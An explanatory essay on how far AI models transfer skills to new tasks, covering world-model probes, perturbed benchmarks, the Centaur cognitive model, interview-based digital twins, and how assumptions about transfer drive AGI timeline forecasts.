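Under Newton's law of gravity, doubling a planet's distance from its sun makes the force between them a quarter as strong. Vafa and colleagues trained their network further, on examples of the forces, and then searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × one of the masses)), so it didn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, which shows that the task was possible.

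The researchers found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on game records almost always chose legal moves, but when asked to reconstruct the board, they often got pieces wrong in ways that left the same moves legal. Pretraining still helped with new tasks. A transformer pretrained on Othello learned to judge which side had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. A network can therefore transfer a good deal of skill even if its picture of the game is incomplete.

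Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure with gravity partly on the format of the data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting codes, so the network had to discover that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu's group used ordinary numbers instead, added some noise during training, and let the network see only the last two positions. For short, equal time steps, two positions are all that Newton's laws require:

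next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

A planet that has moved from 10 to 12 would reach 14 if nothing pulled on it, but gravity changes that slightly. With this design, the researchers could read the force from the network's internal activity almost exactly. When the network saw 100 past positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse instead, and its predictions were better.

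Liu and colleagues' result is good evidence that transformers can represent Newton's law. But they knew the law when they chose to show the network two positions. They also measured what the network represented, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how a network handled a new task. Every orbit in the training data was an ellipse, so training on prediction alone would not necessarily favour Newton's law over Kepler's. A supporter of broad training could reasonably argue that the network needed more varied questions.

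Vafa and colleagues also gave a version of the problem to three language models that had presumably been trained on a lot of text about gravity: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times, along with ten numbers that were forces, though the instructions did not say so. The models had to fill in the missing numbers, and mostly did badly. The test was small, covering only five solar systems, and had no human physicists for comparison. All three models are more than a year old.

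### Changing a familiar problem

A simpler way to test understanding is to change a problem that a model may have memorised. In 2024, researchers at Apple did this with a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models' scores fell when only the numbers changed, and some fell by up to 65% when problems included an irrelevant remark. Suppose a firm orders 40 chairs on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's chairs are slightly smaller. The firm has ordered 70 chairs, but a model that has learned to use every number might subtract five.

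Defenders can object that new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, and that schoolchildren also learn to expect every number in an exam question to matter. Researchers would have to give people the same altered problems to know whether only models make this mistake. The models in that study are also several generations old.

Altering a test can also make it fairer. *lmgame-Bench* uses *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game. Fans have posted its script online, and at first models tended to score higher if their output closely resembled it. The researchers then masked names, reworded the text and required the models to reason about the evidence. After these changes, scores were no longer linked to similarity to the script, and the rankings matched the judged quality of the models' reasoning.

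For the newest models, the closest comparison is probably Learn2Play Bench, where the leading models improved about as much as the best people in games that sometimes reverse common sense. This makes it hard to argue that the models can only repeat familiar patterns, but outsiders can't tell whether developers had trained them on similar reversals.

### From checkable answers to office work

The controlled evidence on office work is thinner. Some of the tests that Huan and colleagues and *lmgame-Bench* used at least resemble parts of it:

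| Training | Test | Before | After | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Shopping on a simulated website | 7.0 | 19.1 | Some transfer, perhaps of the habit of working step by step |
| Sokoban | Writing database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | Negative transfer |
| Mathematics | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | Transfer, or better use of existing skills |
| Mathematics | Following written instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | Little or no transfer |
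| Mathematics | Questions about planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | Partly learning to answer in the right form |

The shopping test is the closest to procurement, since the model has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The model's score nearly tripled after it practised a box-pushing puzzle, but was still low. There was no random-reward control, so it is hard to say what the model had learned.

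Frontier models do much better than this at office tasks, but we can't tell from their scores whether this comes from transfer or wider training. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark introduced in 2025, asks for spreadsheets, presentations and other work products from 44 occupations. A model's score could rise because its developer trained it on similar products, or because practice at code transferred to office work. The cause matters a great deal to employers whose work is unlike anything in the benchmark, though employers who need the products it tests may not care.

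Being good at code clearly does not make a model good at every related skill. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 did all the engineering, but reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. This is evidence of uneven ability, but it doesn't show that nothing transferred, because nobody knows how badly the agents would have done without their training in code.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the difference between checkable and messy work to persist. In his conversation with Cotra, he argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. He also thinks it matters how much harm a mistake does. A tool that drafts a research report can be useful despite some errors, because the reader can discard them, but an agent that buys the wrong thing has already spent the money.

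Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%. A model could therefore gain a lot from practice at mathematics and still be too unreliable to place orders, unless it also learned to notice and correct its mistakes.

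Cotra and Narayanan agree on some evidence that would count against this view. Narayanan names substantial generalisation from games to open-ended tasks. Cotra suggests another example, in which a small team builds an agent that reliably shops or plans a wedding, even if it checks everything three times and costs too much to sell. Narayanan says this would be very convincing, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He had seen no sign that extra computing power alone could make agents that reliable.

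Cotra worries that outsiders might not see such evidence in time. A company could train a flexible learner almost entirely on simulations and its own internal work, and only later apply it to the rest of the economy. The company could test for transfer by keeping procurement out of the training data and measuring how quickly each new model learned it. Outsiders could run the same test, but they would have to trust the company about what it had left out of the training data.

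## Whether imitating people reproduces human minds

A developer could try to copy people, who are already general learners, instead of training a network on task after task. People leave records of much of what they do at a screen. A network could train on those records until it predicted what an accountant would write or click next in almost any situation. A user could then give it a procurement job and have it do what it predicted the accountant would do.

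The argument that such a network would have a human-like mind goes roughly like this:

1. What people say and do depends on what they know, what they want and how they reason.
2. There are far too many situations to store a response to each, so a network that predicts people well must contain some compact procedure for generating responses.
3. The most compact procedure that fits enough behaviour is a model of the thinking behind it.
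4. Training for prediction will therefore eventually produce human-like thinking.

The third step is the doubtful one, because the network might predict the accountant's decisions with shallow rules of thumb, much as a language model might predict text. Suppose the accountant queries any invoice that looks fraudulent, and in ten years of records these happen to be exactly the invoices above £5,000 from new suppliers. A network that learned "new supplier, above £5,000" would predict every decision in the records. But if a long-standing supplier then sent an £800 invoice with an employee's bank details on it, the accountant would query it and the network would pay it.

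*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes the "ascription fallacy" of concluding that a machine works like a person because it behaves like one. Very different internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Wider training data would weaken this objection, since a few records of suspicious bank details would eliminate the rule about size, but other wrong rules would still fit. The employer only needs the predictions to stay accurate when the situation changes, which researchers can test.

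### Centaur

The best-known attempt is a model called Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *Centaur* (2024) and then published it in Nature as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns which pays better. The researchers then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. They added new weights equal to only 0.15% of Llama's existing weights, so Centaur still depends heavily on what Llama learned from ordinary text.

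For each choice, a model receives a penalty that depends on how likely it thought that choice was:

penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to what the person did)

Centaur's average penalty for people outside its training data was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or about 64%. The table converts the other penalties the same way. The cognitive models are formulas psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment.

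| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot machines with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

The second test replaced the spaceships in the story with flying carpets. Centaur beat Llama in every row, so what it learned from people's choices carried over to changed tasks. But its advantage over the cognitive model in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because guessing among three options would give 33%. The training data also included slot-machine experiments with more than three options.

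*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) later tested Centaur on Psych-201, a larger collection of experiments. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur improved on its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The gain is modest, but it is the nearest thing to a reply to critics who doubt that Centaur generalises.

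The same study found that turning a base model into an assistant makes it a slightly worse model of people. The effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but larger in newer Qwen models. Developers reward models for correct answers, which people often don't give. Training on human responses can reverse some of this. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans* (2026) reports that such training made a model's answers harder to tell from people's, even in subjects outside the training data. Prompting the model to behave more like a person had less effect.

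### What the critics tested

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, tested Centaur on three altered versions of each of the four experiments in which it had predicted people best. The first version deleted the instructions, the second replaced them with an order always to press J, and the third kept only the participant's key presses. Centaur still beat the cognitive models in all four experiments when the instructions were missing or misleading, and in two of the four when it had only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions. One such cue might be how often people repeat their last choice.

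They make a good case that such cues help, but a weaker one about understanding. The instruction to press J is an odd test of a model trained to predict people, because the people in the records never received it. A human reader could also work out much of a task from a long record of choices and points. Centaur also did better with the original text than with any of the altered versions.

The result with key presses alone is more damaging, mainly because it casts doubt on the benchmark. If a model can beat the cognitive models without any description of the experiment, beating them is weak evidence that it has captured how people think. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, thought the critics had shifted the burden of proof, though they had not refuted the wider project. Centaur's developers did not respond to Live Science's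 questions before publication.

Other critics looked for behaviour that no person would produce. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) argues that Centaur's developers never tested it severely. Centaur had predicted people's performance well in a digit-memory test, but only with lists of a certain length. According to a summary in Peters's lecture *Large-scale models* (2025), Bowers's group found that Centaur could recall lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, and that it remembered either a whole list or none of it. Most people manage about seven digits and forget a few at a time. The result suggests that Centaur's good predictions on ordinary lists did not come from anything like a human memory.

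Da Pelo and colleagues gave a description of the spaceship task to language models that lacked Centaur's special training, and some predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. This counts against the idea that Centaur's training gave it a uniquely human-like mechanism. It also suggests that ordinary pretraining already lets models predict people fairly well, at least on a well-known task. Supporters of the imitation argument might welcome that result.

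Many psychologists object that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur's success is unsurprising because its training data contain the regularities it has to predict. Marcel Binz, who led the project, agreed in The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, though he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for such theories. The objection matters a great deal to psychology but less to employers, who already hire accountants without a theory of how they think.

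### Predicting a choice and making one

The employer should worry more about what happens when nobody supplies the accountant's earlier decisions. In most of its tests, Centaur was given everything a real participant had done so far and predicted only the next choice, which is much easier than doing the whole task.

Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 rounds, and then the other does for the next 50. A participant starts with the first machine, notices the change and switches to the second from round 54 onwards. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the participant's last choice gets 98 of its 99 predictions right, from round 2 to round 100. But if the same rule has to play by itself, starting with the first machine, it will never switch, because it doesn't learn from the payouts.

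Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran this kind of test. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swapped after round 50. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the next choice but worse at switching machines when it played alone. In some runs it stuck with the first machine throughout, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The choices it had to predict came from a standard formula for learning from rewards, not from people, so the comparison with humans is slightly indirect.

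Two further tests compared Centaur with human data. The first used an experiment in which people explore more when they know they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a cognitive model did, but when it played alone it did not explore more in longer games, even though the experiment was in its training data. The second was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in the training data. Participants have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more mistakes than people did. It often kept to an old rule after the change, and it also abandoned rules that were still correct.

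Binz and colleagues had reported a better result on the same exploration task. They found that when Centaur played alone, it scored about as well as people and explored to a similar degree. Both results could be correct, because the two groups summarised Centaur's play differently. But the disagreement makes it hard to claim that Centaur reliably learns as people do.

Training on choices might not teach a model to learn, plausibly because a participant's previous choice already reflects what the participant has learned. Centaur always received that choice as input during training, so it could predict well by copying the results of the participant's learning. Lake and Baroni's network had to learn new words in every exercise and trained partly on human-like mistakes. It came closer to imitating learning, though only with small invented languages.

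Supporters are more optimistic about using Centaur in place of participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) claims that data from models like Centaur are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments on simulated participants. The researchers then checked the theories against ten human experiments and report that such theories can generalise to people. But these experiments tested choices between pairs of options, so they provide little evidence about whether Centaur can stand in for someone learning a job.

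### The average person and a particular person

Centaur imitates people in general, whereas the accountant's employer wants one accountant. A model can match a population well and still be a poor model of everyone in it. Suppose four people rate a proposal from 1 to 7, and three models try to predict their ratings:

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Average | Individual accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
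| Real ratings | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | – | – |
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 | none |
| Model B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Model C | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0.83 | +1 |

Individual accuracy here is 1 minus the average error divided by the width of the scale. Model A's errors are 2, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so its accuracy is 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. Correlation measures whether a model predicts higher ratings for the people who gave higher ratings.

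Model B matches the average and the spread exactly but ranks the people in reverse order. Model C gets the average wrong but is the only one that correctly distinguishes Ana from Dev. Model A has no information about individuals and still reaches an accuracy of 0.75, so a similar figure in a company's advertising doesn't show that its model can tell people apart. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction for experiments, where a model may reproduce the average effect of a treatment without carrying much information about individual participants.

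### Agents built from interviews

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and his colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere tried to model particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on social issues. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. They first reported that the model matched people's answers to a large national survey, the General Social Survey, 85% as well as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

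Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and added simpler methods for comparison:

| Method | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Model given age, gender and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
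| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

By the original measure, the interview agents now score 69.4 / 79.5, or about 87%. But giving everybody the most common answer would score 59.3 / 79.5, or about 75%. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between those two reference points the interviews cover:

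(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.5

The interviews therefore close half the gap between a generic American and the particular person, and adding survey answers brings that to about two-thirds. This is real knowledge of individuals, and demographic facts provide very little of it.

However, this is mostly knowledge of what people say. Park's participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Models given their interviews and survey answers predicted their choices with an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. So the two-hour interviews did not help predict what someone would do with money, perhaps because people describe their values without showing how they act on them.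 The models also behaved more like textbook profit-maximisers than the participants did, and the extra information did not correct this.

### Digital twins in new experiments

Companies now sell "digital twins", models that are supposed to answer as particular people would. Many researchers build theirs from a public dataset, introduced in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the first twins had an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers.

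Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from political donations to hiring by algorithm, and compared each person with their twin on 164 outcomes.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
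| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over knowing nothing about the person, and the improvement over demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. They helped more with correlation, which is the better measure for predicting which customers will buy a product, but the correlation was still weak at 0.20. Similarly, in Psych-201, adding facts such as age, education and clinical diagnosis made almost no difference to how well models predicted a participant's choices.

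Peng's twins did much worse than Park's results would suggest. The questions seem more likely than the choice of model to be the main reason. Interviews and surveys about attitudes should help most with other questions about attitudes, while many of Peng's studies put people in situations that their earlier answers did not cover. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and no version had a correlation above 0.232. Using Centaur as the base model made the twins worse. The two groups also calculated their results differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

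The twins also tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, whatever their human originals knew. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a famous experiment but none in a newly designed one. The famous result was probably in the model's training data, so the twins were probably imitating the psychology literature rather than people.

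### How much of a person these models copy

Park and colleagues examined how their agents got answers right. They found that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. If someone mentioned being a full-time student, for example, the model could infer, as a well-informed acquaintance would, that they probably had no supervisor at work. Matching people's answers may not require even this kind of inference. A set of decision trees, a much simpler statistical method that doesn't copy anyone's mind, matched 72.6% of answers after training on other participants' responses, almost exactly what Claude achieved with interviews and surveys.

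The models also contain very little information about the person. The average interview was 6,491 words long, or roughly 40 kilobytes, and each of Peng's twins drew on about 128,000 characters of answers. Everything else in a twin comes from the underlying language model, which is the same for everyone. A whole brain emulation would have to reproduce the workings of the entire brain, including memories that nobody asked about.

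A twin's ability to learn a new job must therefore come almost entirely from that language model. If the model can learn procurement as quickly as a person, a twin of the accountant can too, and might do it in something like her style. If the model can't, giving it a transcript of her life story won't make the twin learn procurement that quickly.

Imitation might still produce a human-like learner if developers had records of people getting better at unfamiliar work, including their false starts, and trained a network to reproduce the whole process without being shown a person's choices along the way. Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur, contains people learning, but each record covers a single session and has at most about 33,000 tokens. A full record of the accountant's first clumsy weeks in procurement would be many times longer, and her employer probably kept only the purchase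 orders.

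## How a limit on transfer changes forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have to predict when a network will learn work such as procurement, and they disagree about how far weak transfer should push back the date. In 2023, three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on such forecasts debated theirs in writing for three hours. Habryka published the debate, which shows unusually clearly how a forecaster's opinion about transfer affects the number of years they predict.

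The participants were Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research organisation Epoch. Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs within 4 years. Cotra's median for the same milestone was 13 years and Erdil's was 40. The forecasts were about what AI could do, whether or not employers had adopted it, so slow adoption doesn't explain the difference.

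Kokotajlo and Cotra both used models that estimate how much computing power it would take to train such a system and when developers will have that much. The models treat better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Erdil thought there was an even chance that this kind of model captured most of what mattered, in which case he said he would more or less agree with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to such systems and expected a long wait. He put the chance of waiting more than 75 years at one in three.

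### How much transfer mattered to each of them

Cotra and Erdil both doubted that networks would soon get much better at transfer. Cotra measured them against "savannah-to-boardroom generalisation", her term for how a brain that evolved for hunting antelope can run a company. She thought language models generalised further than sceptics had expected in 2020 but had nothing like this ability.

Cotra compared the AI engineer she expected to a grizzly bear, which is born with instincts for catching salmon. Training could give a model similar instincts for code. Such a model might greatly speed up AI research while remaining poor at learning anything very different. Cotra thought developers could work around the gaps, but that this would take bigger models and more tinkering than Kokotajlo allowed for. She put about 25% probability on progress at least as fast as he forecast, and 15% on progress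 as slow as Erdil forecast or slower.

Erdil thought the gaps would last longer and matter more. He was struck by reports that GPT-4 could not play noughts and crosses, even though its training data could well have included a full solution. He expected that in ten years AI systems would be very good at some things and fail bizarrely at others, and he thought the failures would matter once companies tried to replace people throughout the economy. In his typical scenario, individual AI companies would be earning around $30 billion a year by then, enough to make them valuable but not to transform the economy.

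Kokotajlo found the arguments about weak learning plausible in the abstract but less convincing for AI research, because GPT-4 was already fairly good at coding. He estimated that AI engineers working at ten times human speed would make his team at OpenAI about ten times faster, even with human scientists still in charge.

Some of the 36-year gap comes from different allowances for delay rather than from transfer. Projects usually take longer than people expect, a pattern called the planning fallacy. Kokotajlo allowed for this by adding about three years, while Erdil preferred to multiply. The choice hardly matters for a 4-year forecast, where adding three gives 7 and doubling gives 8, but for a 20-year forecast the same rules give 23 and 40. Kokotajlo argued that the planning fallacy affects forecasts based on imagined steps, and that a correction for it should not be applied to a trend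 line.

### A first-person shooter after an hour

Cotra proposed a test that might settle part of the argument. Developers would train a system to learn new video games, perhaps platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, and reward it for its score in games it had never seen. Then they would give it a first-person shooter, a genre it had never played. Cotra asked Erdil whether he would change his mind if the system got decent at the shooter after about an hour.

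He said that if he saw this in 2025, he would "probably update substantially towards agreeing" with Cotra. Cotra's own forecast would have moved towards Kokotajlo's, because a system that learned this well would need much less tinkering. Habryka wrote in his summary that good transfer would have shortened everyone's forecast, though Kokotajlo did not consider it decisive for his own.

The test is demanding because it limits both kinds of preparation, practice at the genre and time in the new game.

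Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario in stages and asked for the chance of AGI by 2027 as each stage came true. These were their answers:

| Stage, with its date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of it happens | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A better model that can also click and type (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| A popular general-purpose assistant built on it (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
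| A bigger model, decent at some games on its first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| An assistant that keeps learning and that millions treat as a co-worker (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does nearly all the research at its own company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil hardly reacted to the model that played games. Cotra had pointed out that someone with his views should care a lot about how the model was trained, and Erdil assumed that the games would mostly resemble ones it had seen.

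Erdil's estimate jumps from 30% to 95% at the last stage in the table, which surprised Cotra because an AI might do machine-learning research by itself without being able to do everything else. Erdil replied that he had pictured an AI able to run practically the whole laboratory. If it automated the research but could not take over the laboratory's other work, his estimate would be far below 95% and might stay at 30%. Cotra expected an AI that could automate only the research to arrive first, and the general learner to follow within a few years.

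### What changed their minds

In reviews of the dialogue written around the beginning of 2025, none of the three reported seeing anything like the shooter test. They had changed their forecasts for other reasons.

Cotra's timeline had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI agents had improved at programming tasks about twice as fast as she expected. She had expected agents to take two to three years to saturate a set of new benchmarks she had funded, but they seemed on track to do it in one to one and a half. But she had also expected an assistant that could reliably book flights and shop for her before agents could do hour-long coding tasks, and it hadn't arrived. If it had, she said, her timeline would have matched Kokotajlo's. Someone worried about transfer would predict the assistant's absence, although unreliability or a lack of interest from developers could also explain it.

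Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. Erdil shortened his estimate for remote jobs from 40 years to 30. Revenue had impressed him most, but he thought progress in agency and in staying coherent over long tasks had been roughly on trend.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another reviewer, observed that AI was progressing much faster than in Erdil's scenario. Erdil had suggested that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it took less than two. By December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of $30.5 billion, according to figures cited by Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Cotra publishes her forecasts. Erdil had allowed ten years for a single company to reach that level.

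These misses should lower confidence in Erdil's dates. They are weaker evidence against his view of transfer, because olympiad problems have checkable answers and a company can earn a lot from customers who all want help with code.

Kokotajlo also described a disagreement with Erdil that had little to do with transfer. Kokotajlo has ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code, and he thought that within four years AI would probably be able to build and run most of them. As he understood it, Erdil thought this would probably take more than 15 years. In July 2026, less than three years after the dialogue, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research projects. Two projects don't show that AI could build and run most of Kokotajlo's experiments, but his forecast seems to have been much closer than Erdil's.

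### A limit as a cost in computing power

Cotra's compute model offers one way to turn weak transfer into years. As Kokotajlo explained it in Habryka's dialogue, the main calculation is:

training compute = compute per subjective second × number of samples × effective horizon

A subjective second is one second of experience from the learner's point of view. The effective horizon is how many subjective seconds a learner needs to get one useful training signal. Someone balancing a broom on one end finds out in less than a second whether a movement helped. Each lesson takes far more experience for someone running a company, because they may wait months or years to find out whether a decision helped.

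For illustration, suppose each subjective second takes 10¹⁵ operations and training needs 10¹³ samples. With a horizon of one second:

10¹⁵ × 10¹³ × 1 = 10²⁸ operations

With a horizon of a million seconds, or about 12 days, the total is 10³⁴. If the computing power available for training grows fivefold a year, the extra wait is:

ln(1,000,000) / ln(5) ≈ 8.6 years

The answer depends heavily on the growth rate, so the next table uses two alternative rates. Growth of 15 times a year would combine fivefold growth in computing power with a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues estimate.

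| Growth per year | Horizon 1,000 times longer | Horizon 1,000,000 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.0 years | 19.9 years |
| 5 times | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 15 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |

Transfer affects how many of the samples have to be long. Cotra said that by far her biggest reason for expecting long-horizon training had been that models might need it to become good at learning very new things. Kokotajlo thought developers could do nearly all the training on short tasks and add a few long ones as a "cherry on top". He suggested 100 trillion short predictions and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If a short prediction counts as one second, the total experience is:

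10¹⁴ × 1 + 10⁸ × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁴ seconds

Training on the long samples takes as much compute as training on the short ones, so it doubles the total. If compute grows fivefold a year, that adds a delay of about five months. If all 100 trillion samples had to be long, the total would be a million times the original and the delay would be 8.6 years. Nearly all of the difference between the two delays depends on whether skill from short tasks carries over to long ones.

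By the time of the dialogue Cotra mostly agreed with Kokotajlo about this, and later results favour the idea. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, can complete some programming tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, although pretraining rewards a model for predicting one fragment of text at a time. But the 16 hours measure how long a person would take, not an effective horizon, and outsiders don't know how long the tasks in the developers' own reinforcement learning were. Programming also gives quick feedback along the way, unlike running a company.

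Kokotajlo also objected to the formula's first factor, because he had become less keen on using the human brain to estimate it. Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* gives rough figures of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a child's brain and 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token for a frontier model. If ten tokens correspond to one subjective second, which is only a guess, the model uses 1/250 as much compute as the child per subjective second. At fivefold annual growth, using the model's figure instead of the child's would bring the forecast forward by about 3.4 years, almost as much as a thousandfold change in horizon would shift it.

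The model's main weakness is its assumption that more computing power will eventually overcome a limit on transfer, because training on long tasks also takes data. In Cotra and Narayanan's later conversation, Cotra imagined that 10 million rounds of practice on video games might reduce the real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. If each example is a million seconds of legal work, 10,000 examples would take about 1,400 lawyers a year to produce, which a very large firm could supply. Producing 10 million would take 1.4 million lawyers a year, roughly as many as there are in the United States, and somebody would have to record their work.

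### A limit as a chance that current methods fail

Erdil's doubt was different, because he thought the whole approach might be missing something. A forecaster can represent this by mixing two forecasts, one for a world where current methods are enough and one for a world where they aren't. Let *p* be the chance that they are enough. With made-up inputs:

P(by a given date) = *p* × 0.8 + (1 − *p*) × 0.1

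In this example, AI that can do remote work has an 80% chance of arriving by the chosen date if current methods suffice, and a 10% chance if they don't, because somebody might find a better method in time. If *p*, the probability that current methods suffice, is 0.5, the overall forecast is 45%.

Now suppose researchers carry out the shooter test, and it succeeds. Say the chance of seeing this was 40% if current methods suffice and 10% if they don't. The evidence is four times likelier in the first case, so the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, *p* rises to 0.8, and the forecast becomes:

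0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66

Under the same assumptions, the chance of seeing no success is 60% if current methods suffice and 90% if they don't. So if nobody sees one, *p* falls to 0.4 and the forecast to 38%. This is weaker evidence than a success would be, because even methods that suffice might not have produced one yet.

A success is also weaker evidence if the developer may have included similar shooters in the training data, because a system with poor transfer would then be more likely to do well. If the probability of that rises from 10% to 30%, a success is only 1.3 times as likely if current methods suffice as if they don't, and it raises the forecast from 45% to 50% instead of 66%.

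The ARC-AGI-3 result adds less evidence than the ARC-AGI-2 result, because the same companies trained the models for both and the same doubt about practice puzzles applies to both. Treating them as independent successes, each four times as likely if current methods suffice, would count some of the evidence twice and put *p* at 0.94 and the forecast at 76%.

The mixture also explains how people can agree about transfer and still disagree about dates. Kokotajlo thought AI research could speed up without good transfer. Someone who shares that view might replace the 10% with 50%, since automated engineers could help find whatever is missing. The same successful shooter test then raises the forecast from 65% to 74%, which is 9 points instead of 21. Evidence about transfer changes forecasts most for people who, like Erdil, think little will happen without it.

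The inputs are invented, and *p* is hard to define. A network that updates its weights during use might count as a current method or a new one, depending on how much its developers had to change. Still, Erdil reasoned similarly. He gave the compute-based models a 50% chance of being basically right and said that he would then roughly agree with Cotra, whose median was 13 years. That implies at least a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) within 13 years. His long median came from the 50% chance that those models were wrong.

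### What current forecasts are about

The best-known short forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works. Its members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. Their forecasts use several milestones:

- An Automated Coder is good enough at programming that a leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
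- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would prefer it, with no human researchers, to a team of the world's best researchers with no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Only the last would clearly include procurement. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

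An August update from the AI Futures Project shows how little such a forecast can depend on transfer. One of its methods starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

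log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

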